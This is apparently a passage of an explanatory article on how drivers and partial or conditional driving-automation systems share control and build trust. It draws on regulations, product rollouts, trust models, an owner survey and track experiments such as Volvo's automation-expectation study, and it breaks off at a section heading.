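# Trust between drivers and driving systems: shared control, literal commands and unstated intentions

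## How a driver and a car share the driving

Driving automation uses sensors, software and motors to do some or all of a car's steering, braking and accelerating. In most cars that have it, the system works alongside a driver. The driver has to judge what the car will do next, and the car's software has to estimate what the driver is doing and will do next. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, treat this as a problem of trust and prediction between two partners. Much of what they know about it comes from research on robots and simulated aircraft rather than cars.

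### Who watches the road

The usual scale for driving automation comes from SAE International, which sets engineering standards. It runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). Levels 2 and 3 matter most here because at both, a driver and a system depend on each other during the same trip.

At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed. The driver must do the rest of the driving, watch the road and supervise the system, and remains responsible at all times, even while the car steers and brakes without help. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the international rule from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers such systems under the name driver control assistance systems (DCAS). The drafters expected these systems to miss some things on the road and counted on the driver to make up for it.

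At Level 3, or conditional automation, the car drives itself under set conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over when prompted. In the Level 3 cars that China admitted to its roads in December 2025, drivers may turn their attention from the road briefly, according to People's Daily's *China makes significant progress toward commercial application of autonomous driving*. They may not close their eyes for long, leave the seat or undo the seat belt, and if they do, the car prompts them to take over. In China Daily's *L3 autonomous driving takes to city streets* (2026), Liu Fawang, an official at a centre under China's industry ministry, said that responsibility falls on the driver at Levels 1 and 2, but at Level 3 it can fall on the driver, the carmaker or the system's supplier.

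So the line between the two levels depends on who watches the road, not on where the driver's hands are. Some Level 2 cars let drivers rest their hands in their laps at 130 km/h. The line is easy to get wrong. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* describes a crash in Jiangxi Province in October 2025 that killed a family of three when a Changan sedan in assisted mode hit a broken-down semi-trailer. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds, and the car had failed to detect the trailer. Investigators named over-reliance and distraction as the main causes. The drafters of Regulation No. 171 had foreseen that drivers tend to trust a system more, and supervise it less closely, the better it works.

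### Shared and traded control

A driver and a driving system can divide a task in two basic ways. In shared control, both act on the task at the same time. In traded control, only one of them has the task at a time, and they hand it back and forth.

Suppose a car on a motorway comes up behind a slow lorry. Under shared control, the system indicates and begins to steer into the passing lane. The driver finds the path too close to the lorry and turns the wheel a little further out. The system stays on, and the car follows a line that reflects both inputs. In some designs, the driver also feels the system's input as force on the steering wheel, and the system senses the driver's input in the same way. Carmakers already sell versions of this. In the new iX3, according to BMW Group's *Smart, Safe, Symbiotic* (2025), a driver can make slight corrections to the steering or braking without switching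 the assistance off. Mercedes-Benz's *MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO* describes similar steering adjustments.

Under traded control, the driver and the car take turns steering. To pass a lorry, the driver might switch the assistance off, overtake, return to the lane and switch it on again. Alternatively, the car might pass the lorry by itself, with the driver touching nothing until the car is back in lane. The two handovers are delicate because the driver and the system could each be relying on the other to steer.

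At Level 2, the driver is responsible for the manoeuvre whether the driver or the system is steering. The system's obligations, however, depend on who starts the manoeuvre. Under UNECE's text, when the system starts it, the system must be designed to aim at following national traffic rules. When the driver starts it, the system only assists and does not check that the manoeuvre is legal, so if a driver orders an overtake where overtaking is forbidden, the system may carry it out.

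### Four levels of cooperation

Turning the wheel is the last step in a longer process, and driver and car can cooperate at every step. *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reviews the best-known account of this process, by the engineer Mica Endsley. A person perceives the elements of a situation, comprehends what they mean, projects what will happen next, and then decides and acts. If comprehension is counted as part of perception, a person and a car can work together at four levels: perception, projection, decision and action. These levels are unrelated to the SAE levels.

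The first is perceiving, where the car and the driver can each notice things the other misses. The car's radar might pick up a motorcycle in the driver's blind spot, while the driver recognises that the figure at the roadside is a police officer waving traffic into the other lane.

The second is predicting what other cars will do. BMWBLOG describes a BMW development car in Munich that detected another car signalling to merge and slowed to let it in. The driver can check the system's prediction against other cues, such as whether the other car is hesitating.

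A driver and a car can also share the planning, even if the car then does all of the steering. On the motorway, BMW's system can suggest a lane change before an interchange, and the driver confirms it with a glance at the wing mirror.

The last level is executing, as when both of them steer around the lorry.

A car can do nearly all of the work at one level and much less at another. On a clear motorway, a Level 2 system may execute every manoeuvre while the driver still has to perceive everything. An error at one level also affects the levels that follow. In the Jiangxi crash, the system failed at the first level by not detecting the trailer, so it did not plan or carry out an evasive manoeuvre, and the distracted driver did not compensate.

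### Teammate or tool

Gao and colleagues take their definition of a team from the psychologist Eduardo Salas, who describes it as two or more individuals who have specified roles and adapt to one another as they work towards goals they share and value. By this definition, a driver and a car are a team only if they have a common goal, have interdependent roles and adjust to each other. Members of a mere group work largely independently.

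A driver and a Level 2 car share a goal, at least in part. Both are meant to bring the car safely to its destination, but the driver may be in a hurry while the system keeps to the speed limit. Their roles are also interdependent, since the system may not drive unsupervised and a driver with hands off the wheel depends on it to steer. Mutual adjustment is harder. Drivers routinely adapt to their cars, but the reverse is less common, although *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points to advanced driving systems that can learn a driver's preferences and tailor their driving to them.

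The 2025 chapter also reports a more permissive standard, from the psychologist Thomas O'Neill and colleagues. They define a human-AI team as at least one person and one machine agent with interdependent roles. The agent must have considerable freedom to decide, and the people must regard it as an independent entity. A car that starts to overtake unprompted might qualify, but a simple lane-keeping aid would not. Awkwardly, the answer depends partly on the driver, so the same car could count as a teammate for one person but not for another.

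The best argument for the teammate view is that the driver has to predict what the car will do as well as know how to operate it. A car that decides when to pull out acts on its own estimate of the traffic, so the driver has to anticipate its decisions, much as one would a colleague's. Gao and colleagues object that most earlier models of awareness in human-machine work treat the machine as one more feature of the surroundings. Such models leave out what the machine has detected and how the driver and the machine share their understanding of the road. A designer who relies on these models is likely to neglect both.

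The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman makes the best-known case against treating automation as a teammate. As Gao and colleagues summarise it, the metaphor could lead people to lose control of the systems they use. Shneiderman puts automation and human control on separate axes, so that a design can score high on both, whereas the traditional single scale treats every gain in automation as a loss of human control. Antilock brakes, for example, regulate brake pressure faster than any person could, while the driver still decides when to brake. If a design can combine the two, people can benefit from automation without treating it as a teammate. Also, unlike a human teammate, a Level 2 system cannot answer for a mistake.

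Performance data give little support to the teammate view. A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which the 2025 chapter cites, found that people and AI working together did not on average outperform the better of the two working alone. The combinations gained more in creating content than in making decisions. Neither task is much like holding a lane at speed, so for driving the result is mainly a reason not to assume that a driver and a car together must do better than either alone.

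Gao and colleagues compromise by treating the machine as both tool and teammate, with the human leading. For partial automation, the tool view seems clearly right about responsibility, which the rules leave with the driver. The teammate view is right about prediction, which takes more work as cars start more manoeuvres themselves. Calling the car a "partner" can acknowledge that work without implying that the car shares responsibility.

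### Rules and products at the end of 2026

Regulation No. 171 came into force in September 2024, and regulators have loosened it since. GlobalAutoRegs (2024) lists a first set of amendments as adopted. These covered manoeuvres that the system starts and let the system skip some requests to put hands on the wheel. A second set followed in June 2026, at the same sessions where regulators adopted a separate UN regulation for automated driving systems (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). The second set should take effect in January 2027.

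*UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety campaign group, reports that the new version lets a car overtake or make other manoeuvres without the driver's confirmation. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel on motorways but must keep them on it on all other roads, including city streets. The system must check that the driver is looking ahead. ETSC objects that people are poor at supervising a machine for long periods, and that a driver can look at the road while thinking of something else. The second point is hard to dispute, since the 2024 text states that monitoring systems cannot directly assess whether a driver's mind is on the road. According to GlobalAutoRegs' record of the working party, Norway's delegate was concerned that the changes may bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

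Several hands-free partial systems have European approval:

- **BMW** offers hands-off motorway driving at up to 130 km/h in the iX3. The launch markets were Germany, Austria, Italy, France, the Benelux countries, Switzerland and Liechtenstein.
- **Ford** has approval for hands-off motorway driving with BlueCruise, according to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority.
- **Mercedes-Benz** plans to bring a hands-free motorway system, also for speeds up to 130 km/h, to Germany at the end of 2026 and across the United States during 2027. Ashby (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US*, adds that the car will be able to start a lane change itself to pass a slower vehicle.
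- **Tesla** goes furthest. The Netherlands approved its Assisted Driving system, formerly Full Self-Driving (Supervised), in April 2026, and other countries, most recently Finland, have accepted it since. Drivers may keep their hands off the wheel even in cities, while cameras check their attention. EU member states may vote on it on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

The German makers are more cautious in town. BMW's city system, due in Germany in 2027, requires hands on the wheel. After the car has stopped for pedestrians, the driver has to press the accelerator gently before it moves off, although it could do so unaided. Mercedes-Benz has German approval for a Level 2 system that follows a whole navigation route, including city streets. *Mercedes-Benz becomes first carmaker to get regulatory approval* (2026) reports that selected customers in Stuttgart and Munich get it from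 December. The system is already on sale in China and should go on general sale in Germany and the United States in the first half of 2027.

Mercedes-Benz and BMW have meanwhile pulled back from conditional automation, or Level 3. Mercedes began offering its system, Drive Pilot, in Germany in 2022, at first only up to 60 km/h in heavy traffic and later up to 95 km/h. It left the system out of the renewed S-Class and EQS, citing weak demand and high production costs, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. Jacobs writes in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that Drive Pilot had also been the only Level 3 system available to American drivers, who could use it on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight, at up to 40 mph. BMW sold its own Level 3 system from 2024 to mid-2026 for about 146,000 Czech crowns,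 or roughly €6,000. It worked on approved stretches of German motorway at up to 60 km/h. BMW's development chief, Joachim Post, says in Auto.cz's *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3* that not every customer will pay for the extra sensors and backup systems when a good Level 2 system helps at higher speeds and on more of the trip.

China has moved the other way, but slowly. The two models it admitted in December 2025 may drive themselves only on designated roads, at up to 80 km/h in Beijing and up to 50 km/h in congested traffic in Chongqing. In February 2026, private buyers could not order either model and could ride in one only by booking it as a taxi, a Changan manager said in People's Daily's *中国の自動運転技術の商業化応用に向けた決定的な一歩*. In October, Sina's *我国L3级自动驾驶准入车型有哪些* (2026), a post on a news portal, still counted only those two models. Private buyers in Germany, the United States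 or China therefore apparently cannot order a new car with conditional automation at present. That may soon change. Changan's general manager expects mass production in 2027, according to Gasgoo's *Zhao Fei* (2026), and TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026) reports that BYD already has several test cars on the road.

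## What trust in a driving partner is

Two definitions of trust dominate research on how people work with machines. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), who studied trust inside organisations, define it as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". This willingness rests on an expectation that the other party will do something important, whether or not anyone can monitor or control that party. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), instead define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and that person stands to lose.

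The definitions differ on whether trust is an opinion or a willingness to act on it. *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) gives the example of a driver who may say they trust a satnav to find the best route in rush hour, but stay on their usual road anyway. The paper connects the two definitions by proposing that drivers decide whether to follow the satnav by weighing their opinion of it against every alternative that doesn't involve it, such as their own reading of the traffic. Someone with a middling opinion of a car's lane centring might therefore still use it late at night, because their own steering seems worse.

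A definition for drivers can draw on both. Trust is the driver's willingness to depend on the system when there is risk, based on what the driver expects it to do. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's remark about monitoring matters for partial automation (Level 2) because the rules require drivers to keep watching the road, so a driver who does so does not necessarily distrust the car.

Drivers can trust a system too much as well as too little. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, describe calibrated trust as trust that corresponds exactly to what the system can do and how it is actually performing. Drivers then use the system where it works well and avoid relying on it where it doesn't. Lee and See add that trust can also be too coarse. Ideally it differs between a system's functions and changes with conditions. A driver might trust the car to keep its distance but not to change lanes,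 or trust its driving more than its advice, and trust all of these less in fog.

### What trust rests on

In 1994 the researcher Bonnie Muir proposed three grounds for trust in machines, which she adapted from a theory of trust between people. Jieun Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020) describes them. Predictability is how consistently the machine acts in a given situation. A car that always settles at the same distance behind a lorry is predictable. Dependability concerns the whole machine rather than any one action or part. The driver comes to think of the car as one they can count on. Faith is trust that goes beyond the evidence, as when a driver who has used the system only in summer expects it to cope with snow.

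Muir expected people to base their trust first on predictability, then on dependability and finally on faith. But when she and Neville Moray tested this with people running a simulated milk pasteurisation plant, faith best predicted overall trust at the start, then dependability, and finally predictability. That makes some sense, since someone new to a machine has no record of its behaviour to go on.

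Jieun Lee repeated the plant experiment with 12 male students and again with engineering students, then ran another study in a driving simulator with partial automation. *Developing human-machine trust* (Abe, Lee and colleagues, 2021) also reports the driving study. Dependability was generally the best predictor of trust in both the plant and driving studies. The order in which the grounds of trust matter is therefore unsettled. For driving, the evidence favours dependability, which suggests that drivers judge the car as a whole more than its separate actions.

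Lee and See sort the information behind trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does and has done. Process is how it works, and purpose is why its designers built it. For a driver using lane centring on a motorway, weeks without a drift are information about performance. The fact that a camera reads the painted lines is information about process, and gives the driver reason to take care where the paint has worn away. The fact that the designers meant the system for motorways is information about purpose, and gives the driver reason to switch it off in a village.

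Performance corresponds roughly to Muir's predictability, process to dependability, and purpose to faith. The last match is loose because faith means trusting beyond the evidence, and a driver can look up a system's purpose in the manual.

Trust based on several kinds of information tends to be more stable than trust based on one. Lee and See draw on research about people, which found that trust is less fragile when someone understands another person's motives than when they know only that the person has behaved reliably. A car has no motives, so the finding applies only as far as drivers can learn what its designers intended. It may still explain why two drivers who have had no trouble with a system react differently to its first mistake. A driver who knows about the camera can attribute a drift to worn lane paint and keep trusting the system on good roads. The other driver's trust was based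 only on the system's clean record, so the mistake undermines it.

### Reliance, comfort and readiness to take over

Reliance is what the driver leaves to the system. It usually follows trust, but Lee and See point out that an operator may trust a machine and still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than it saves.

Drivers may also use a system they do not much trust. In *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, Jeevanandam and Jain (2025) had 16 people drive through a simulated city with a conditional automation (Level 3) system that they could switch on and off. In their model, a driver uses the system if trust is high enough, perceived risk is low enough or mental workload is high enough, so a high workload alone can lead a driver to use it. Trust, perceived risk or both accounted for most participants'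 choices, and workload played a part for only one. Jeevanandam and Jain think this is because the drivers had no second task. Workload would probably matter more for drivers who also had children to look after.

Comfort is easy to confuse with trust. *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023), by researchers from BMW and six universities, urges a clear distinction between the two, but they often rise and fall together. In *Physiological Assessment of Driver Trust in Automated Vehicles Under Distinct Driving Styles*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) put 13 drivers in a simulator with a car that sometimes cornered too fast, accelerated hard and touched the kerb. This aggressive style lowered trust and raised discomfort. But a driver whose car brakes early and firmly whenever another vehicle edges towards its lane may be quite sure that it will never hit anything and still feel carsick. Another driver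 may enjoy a very smooth ride but be unwilling to look away from the road for a second.

A driver's readiness to take over also does not always show how much they trust the system. Liu, Hiraoka and Tanaka (2019), in *Explicit behaviors affected by driver's trust in a driving automation system*, studied people using simulated adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and distance but does not steer. A camera tracked each driver's right foot. Of the ten people with usable data, most sometimes moved the foot well away from the pedals when they fully trusted the system. Two very cautious drivers kept the foot on the pedals even at full trust, and sometimes took it off when they trusted the system less.

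Two people are a small sample, but their behaviour is sensible enough. A driver can cover the brake while still believing that the car will slow down. *Trust in automated vehicles* gives a similar example of good calibration, in which a driver prepares to resume driving because they expect a takeover request (the system's call to take back control).

### How researchers measure trust

Nobody can observe trust directly, so researchers either ask people about it or infer it from what they do.

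**Questionnaires** are the most common method. *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2021) used a short one designed for automated driving. People used a seven-point scale to rate six statements about what they had just seen, for example that they trusted the automation, that the situation was risky or that they would have driven better themselves. In many studies, people answer questions only before and after a drive, so the results miss rises and falls in trust in between. According to Wisniewski and colleagues, such questions also measure people's attitude rather than their willingness to act. A change in attitude too small to show up on a scale can still alter someone's decision.

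Liu and colleagues had drivers report their trust continuously using paddles on the steering wheel. Drivers held down neither paddle for complete trust, one for moderate trust and both for complete distrust. This method records changes in trust as they happen, but it counts a driver who forgets about the paddles as fully trusting.

**Gaze** can be recorded without interrupting anyone. Drivers who trust a system tend to check on it less often. *Trust in automated vehicles* cites a 2016 study by Hergeth and colleagues that found a strong relationship between reported trust and monitoring. But gaze and reported trust don't always match. Li and colleagues also tested a hesitant car, which stopped for too long, crept forward and braked early. Drivers did not rate it significantly less trustworthy than a car that drove normally, but the average number of long fixations, in which the eyes rest on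 one spot for more than 400 milliseconds, rose from about 115 to about 201.

Li and colleagues suggest that the drivers may have lost some trust in the car's decisions without reporting it. A simpler explanation is that drivers had more time to look at things, since the hesitant car drove the same route and presumably took longer. Their average fixation was shorter than with the normal car.

Gaze is even harder to interpret in Level 2 cars that monitor the driver. People may look ahead to avoid a prompt from the car, whether or not they trust it.

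**Interventions**, such as braking or switching the system off, show how people act when their safety depends on it. At the end of Liu and colleagues' experiment, a trailer ahead swerved around a stopped vehicle that the cruise control could hardly respond to. Five of the ten drivers crashed. Among the nine who braked, drivers with higher trust tended to brake later (a correlation of 0.75). One trusting driver braked late but hard enough to stop less than half a metre from the vehicle.

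Such events are rare, so on real roads this measure yields little data about the situations that matter most. Everyday interventions are ambiguous. A driver may press the accelerator because they are in a hurry, or fail to brake because they are not looking.

What people report can differ from what they do, even within one experiment. Ayoub and colleagues showed 42 students videos of a Level 3 car in situations such as a broken-down lorry at the roadside. Each session opened with ten videos in which the car always succeeded for one group and always failed for the other. In the next twenty, it succeeded 95%, 80% or 70% of the time. In both groups, participants' ratings quickly adjusted to the car's accuracy, but their decisions about whether to take over, made while each video was paused, still depended on the first ten videos. A driver might say that a car has improved and go on treating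 it as if it had not. However, these participants were only watching and had nothing to lose if they chose wrongly.

*Trust in automated vehicles* recommends combining several measures of trust and repeating them over time. It also notes that most studies take place in simulators and last about two hours per person, which is short given that trust may take months to develop.

### A model of changing trust

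Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, offer a simple model of how trust changes with experience. They represent a person's trust as a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over values between 0 and 1, and use its average as their prediction:

trust = a / (a + b)

Here *a* stands for good experience and *b* for bad. The starting values reflect the person's attitude before the first event. Each success adds a fixed amount to *a*, and each failure adds a fixed amount to *b*. Guo and Yang estimate these amounts separately for each person, and for most people a failure adds more to *b* than a success adds to *a*.

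The numbers in this example are invented. A driver starts with a = 2 and b = 2, each success has a weight of 1, and each failure has a weight of 5.

| Event | a | b | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Ten successes | 12 | 2 | 12/14 = 0.86 |
| One failure | 12 | 7 | 12/19 = 0.63 |
| Thirty further successes | 42 | 7 | 42/49 = 0.86 |

The driver needs ten successes to reach a trust level of 0.86, and thirty to return to it after a single failure. A second failure at that point would lower trust by less than the first did, to 42/54, or 0.78, because the driver now has more experience to weigh it against.

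If the system's reliability stays constant, trust eventually settles at rs / (rs + (1 − r)f), where *r* is the share of successes, and *s* and *f* are the weights of a success and a failure. With the invented weights, trust settles at 0.64 for a system that succeeds 90% of the time and at 0.95 for one that succeeds 99% of the time. Someone who gives failures much more weight than successes can therefore end up with a trust score well below the system's success rate.

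Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who worked with four simulated drones. The drones flagged possible threats, sometimes wrongly, and each person rated their trust after each of 100 trials. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's predictions had a root mean square error of 0.072, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. The comparison was not quite fair, because Guo and Yang gave every model only the drones' record, and the least accurate model was designed to use people's behaviour as well.

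The model did not fit everyone. Most participants' trust changed with the drones' performance and then settled, but some people's trust kept fluctuating, and four people reported very low trust almost throughout.

Some of this probably carries over to driving. *Trust in automated vehicles* describes an on-road study by Beggiato and colleagues in which 15 people who had never used adaptive cruise control drove with it ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth, much as the model predicts.

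It is harder to say what counts as an event. The drone operators learned after every trial whether the drones had been right, but a driver may never find out that the car failed to see a cyclist who happened to stop. An hour on an empty motorway also doesn't obviously give a driver sixty times as much experience as a minute. *Trust in automated vehicles* argues for counting experience in distinct situations rather than in time or distance.

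The model also ignores the order of events. Ten successes followed by a failure give the same result as a failure followed by ten successes. People seem to give recent events more weight, which is why *Iterative Recommendations based on Monte Carlo Sampling and Trust Estimation* (2025), a paper on route advice for drivers, uses a different updating rule. Ayoub and colleagues' results also suggest this. Both groups' trust ratings soon followed the car's accuracy, whether the group had first seen ten failures or ten successes in the videos. With the invented weights, the model would have predicted a trust of only 0.27 for the first group by the end of the 95% session and 0.82 for the second.

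### Four premises and a rival view

Some designers want cars to act on a driver's unstated intentions, meaning goals or manoeuvres that the driver has not put into a command. The claim that this would improve trust and reliance has four premises:

1. A driver's commands never fully say what the driver wants.
2. Drivers expect a partner to fill the gap.
3. A partner that fills it gains trust, and one that does not loses it.
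4. Trust gained this way leads to better reliance.

Most commands for a manoeuvre leave a lot unspecified. A driver who indicates left has not said which gap to take, how hard to accelerate or when to move back. A command such as switching the system off may be an exception.

It is less certain that drivers expect the car to work out the rest, and this probably depends on the car. Few people expect it of ordinary cruise control, but they have more reason to expect it of a car that suggests lane changes on its own.

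The central claim is that a car gains trust by filling the gap, and the most relevant experiments use robots and simulated crew members that anticipate people's needs. But a car that guesses will sometimes guess wrong. With the invented weights above, it would need thirty good guesses for every bad one, a success rate of about 97%, just to hold trust at 0.86. A car that follows commands literally avoids this risk, although its driver may count every unmet wish as a small failure.

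The step from trust to better reliance looks weakest. Better reliance means leaving to the car what it can do, which is not the same as leaving more to it. The drivers who trusted Liu and colleagues' cruise control most were the slowest to brake when it could not handle the situation. A driver who has seen a car correctly predict when they want to overtake might assume that it is also better than other cars at detecting a stopped lorry, which it may not be.

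The rival view is that reliability alone explains trust, and good evidence shows that performance matters a great deal. In *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025), researchers varied how risky people thought automated cars were and whether the car they experienced made errors. Beliefs about risk affected trust at first but had no significant direct effect after the drive, when the car's errors mattered far more. Trust ratings in Ayoub and colleagues' study followed the car's accuracy, and Guo and Yang predicted most people's trust from the drones' record and a few of each person's earlier ratings.

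But none of these studies varied whether the machine anticipated what people wanted, so they cannot show that anticipation makes no difference. Reliability is also a poor explanation for the four people who hardly trusted the drones at all.

Whether the two views conflict depends on what "reliable" means. Lee and See judge performance by whether the automation achieves the operator's goals. By that standard, a car that obeys a command but doesn't achieve what the driver wanted has performed badly, so the view that reliability alone explains trust already includes most of the case for anticipation. The views conflict only if a reliable car is one that carries out its commands without error. Researchers could then test them by comparing two cars with the same error rate, one that does only what the driver commands and one that also acts on what the driver has left unsaid. If reliability alone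 explains trust, drivers should trust both cars equally.

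## How drivers form expectations of the system

A driver's mental model is their picture of what the system perceives, what it can do and what it will do next. A crude model can still work most of the time. A driver who thinks the car follows the painted lines and brakes for anything in front of it will predict its behaviour correctly on most motorway trips, but will be wrong when there is a sack of rubbish ahead that the sensors do not register.

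Drivers form their expectations of the system from the product's name and advertising, any instruction they get, other cars they have driven and their own time on the road. The premise that drivers expect the system to fill in what they leave unsaid, as a partner would, does not hold for a driver who thinks of the car as a device that carries out inputs.

### Names and advertising

Before the first drive, drivers have little to go on except what they have read or heard about the system. Tesla originally sold its most advanced system as Full Self-Driving Capability, although it is only partial automation (Level 2). In December 2025, a California judge found that Tesla's advertising had falsely suggested that the cars could drive themselves, according to Znews' *Tin tưởng AI quá mức, cựu Giám đốc Uber gặp tai nạn*. In the United States, Tesla now adds "(Supervised)" to the name.

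The ruling does not show how many drivers the name misled. Better evidence on what owners believe comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2025), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, surveyed 1,260 American owners of cars with partial automation between August 2023 and March 2024. The owners were split about evenly among Tesla's Autopilot, General Motors' Super Cruise, Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. All of them drove at least once a week and used the system at least sometimes. They also had to find an item, such as the set speed, on a picture of the car's display, which was meant to screen out people who didn't know the system.

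General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise allow hands-free driving on certain roads, while Tesla's Autopilot and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist require hands on the wheel. Owners' beliefs hardly reflected this difference, despite years of heavy advertising for hands-free driving. Among Ford owners, 47% thought they could drive hands-free for 30 seconds or longer, but so did 45% of Tesla owners and 38% of Nissan owners. Only 34% of General Motors owners thought so, and 59% thought their system was not designed for extended hands-free driving at all. Mueller and colleagues suggest that drivers may misread the cars' reminders to pay attention.

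### What owners expect when they turn the wheel

The survey's main question was what happens when a driver steers within the lane while the system is on. In a cooperative design, lane centring stays on and the driver and the system steer together. Ford's and Nissan's systems worked this way at the time. Tesla's and General Motors' systems switched lane centring off as soon as the driver steered, and General Motors' came back on only after the driver returned the car to the middle of the lane. Respondents watched a video, filmed from the driver's seat, of a car moving gently to one side of its lane and back. They then said how their own system would respond.

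Most owners in all four groups said their lane centring would stay on when they steered. A smaller share thought it would come back on by itself afterwards, and only a small minority thought it would switch off fully. Most Tesla and General Motors owners were therefore wrong about their cars, which they had owned for an average of 21 and 14 months respectively. A Tesla owner who nudges the car away from a lorry and then relaxes may be relying on lane centring that has switched off.

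Experience had not corrected these owners, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that other driver aids may be the reason. Automatic emergency braking and lane departure prevention both stay on while the driver steers, so people may expect the same of lane centring. The survey did not test this. Owners may also get little evidence either way, since many of the system's steering corrections are too small to see.

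The result gives the premise some support. A driver may turn the wheel to move a little further left or to take back control. Tesla's and General Motors' designs always treated the turn as taking back control, but most owners assumed it would be treated as a small correction. Owners also liked their system's response better if they believed that it stayed on or came back on by itself. They therefore seem to expect the car to make some allowance for what they mean. However, the question was about a driver who had already acted, and a car can allow a correction without guessing what the driver wants.

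Only 13% to 18% of owners in each group preferred to be involved in the steering, while 66% to 76% preferred to let the system handle things on its own.

Owners of differently designed cars still differed in what they said they would do. They watched three more videos, each showing a car of their own make driving itself in the left lane of a motorway. In the first, the road was empty. In the second, the car overtook a pickup whose trailer was close to the lane line. In the third, the trailer swerved in and out of its lane before the car overtook it.

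| Owners' answers with the system on | Tesla | General Motors | Ford | Nissan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane centring stays on while the driver steers | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Would steer to one side, empty road | 11% | 16% | 22% | 22% |
| Would steer to one side, trailer on the line | 27% | 33% | 39% | 37% |
| Would steer to one side, swerving trailer | 33% | 33% | 44% | 41% |
| Would have no hands on the wheel, swerving trailer | 9% | 11% | 7% | 3% |

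Mueller and colleagues adjusted the steering answers for what each person would do in the same spot without the system. After this adjustment, owners of cooperative systems were 36% more likely than the others to say they would steer to one side on the empty road, and 26% and 29% more likely in the two trailer scenes. They were also 40% and 48% less likely to say they would drive hands-free beside the trailer, but there was no real difference in hands-free driving on the empty road.

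Owners of both kinds of system held much the same belief about how their cars worked, so a belief they could put into words can't explain the difference. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the system's influence is largely implicit. Perhaps drivers whose lane centring cuts out whenever they touch the wheel learn to leave it alone without noticing why. But the owners chose their cars, and Ford and Nissan may attract drivers who like to steer. Participants also reported only what they intended to do, in response to a video they watched at home.

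### Thirty minutes without a fault

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known experiment on how smooth automated driving affects drivers' expectations. In it, 106 Volvo employees supervised a Volvo XC90 on a Swedish test track. Special software made the XC90 follow another car almost perfectly for half an hour, at up to 70 km/h. Then the car ahead swerved around an object in the lane, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag. Drivers could already have seen the object through a bend, about 14 seconds before they reached it.

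The first 30 drivers had been told only to supervise. Their car braked by itself, so nobody could crash, and only one driver began to steer before it braked. Eleven had looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at some point in the drive, and one was asleep when the object appeared.

The car did nothing about the object for the other 76 drivers. Sixteen had read a two-page manual about their role and the system's limits. The remaining 60 had half an hour of training, with videos, which told them that the car did not detect objects on the road. All 76 got reminders if they looked away for too long, and half of the trained drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of the 76 (28%) hit the object. The hands-on-wheel requirement made no visible difference, with nine crashes among the 30 drivers who had it and seven among the 30 who didn't.

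The reminders did make drivers look at the road more. Shortly before the conflict, drivers who received them were looking at the road ahead 93% of the time, compared with 76% in the first group. The five people who hit the bag after reading the manual all kept their eyes on the car's path throughout the last five seconds. One had been about to steer but thought the car would steer away from it.

Drivers interpret what they see using their mental model of the system. A driver who expects the car to deal with obstacles has a reason to wait when one comes into view. The driver discovers the mistake only when the car fails to slow down, and by then there may be no time left to react. Eleven of the 16 trained drivers who crashed said they had realised too late that they needed to act. Victor and colleagues compare the situation to two badminton players who each leave the shuttlecock to the other.

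Many of these drivers expected the car to avoid the obstacle without a command, even after a class had told them that it might not. This is fairly strong evidence that drivers expect the system to act on intentions they haven't stated. But every driver wants to avoid a parked car, so it doesn't follow that they would expect the car to know that they are in a hurry or that they dislike driving next to lorries.

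There are other possible explanations for the crashes besides the drivers' expectations. Several of those who crashed said they had not noticed the object until the car ahead swerved, so some may have looked without seeing. Among the trained drivers, those who crashed were also more likely to have taken their eyes off the path in the last few seconds (38%, against 7% of those who did not crash). Drivers who crashed also reported higher trust in the car (6.2 against 3.8 on a seven-point scale), but they gave that rating afterwards, when having trusted the car was a natural excuse.

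The 28% figure is also not a crash rate for real roads. The drivers worked for the carmaker, a safety driver sat in the car, and some people said that hitting the target would probably have been harmless. Two of the five who hit the bag after reading the manual had chosen not to intervene.

*Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) later re-examined the recordings of 54 of the drivers. It found three patterns of behaviour before the conflict that were associated with crashing, and used them to work on an algorithm that predicts who is likely to crash. If such predictions prove reliable on the road, a car might be able to detect a driver with the wrong expectations before they cause harm. For now, the European hands-free systems mainly check that the driver is looking ahead. The Volvo experiments suggest that such a check can get drivers to look at the road without changing what they expect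 of the system.

### Briefings against experience

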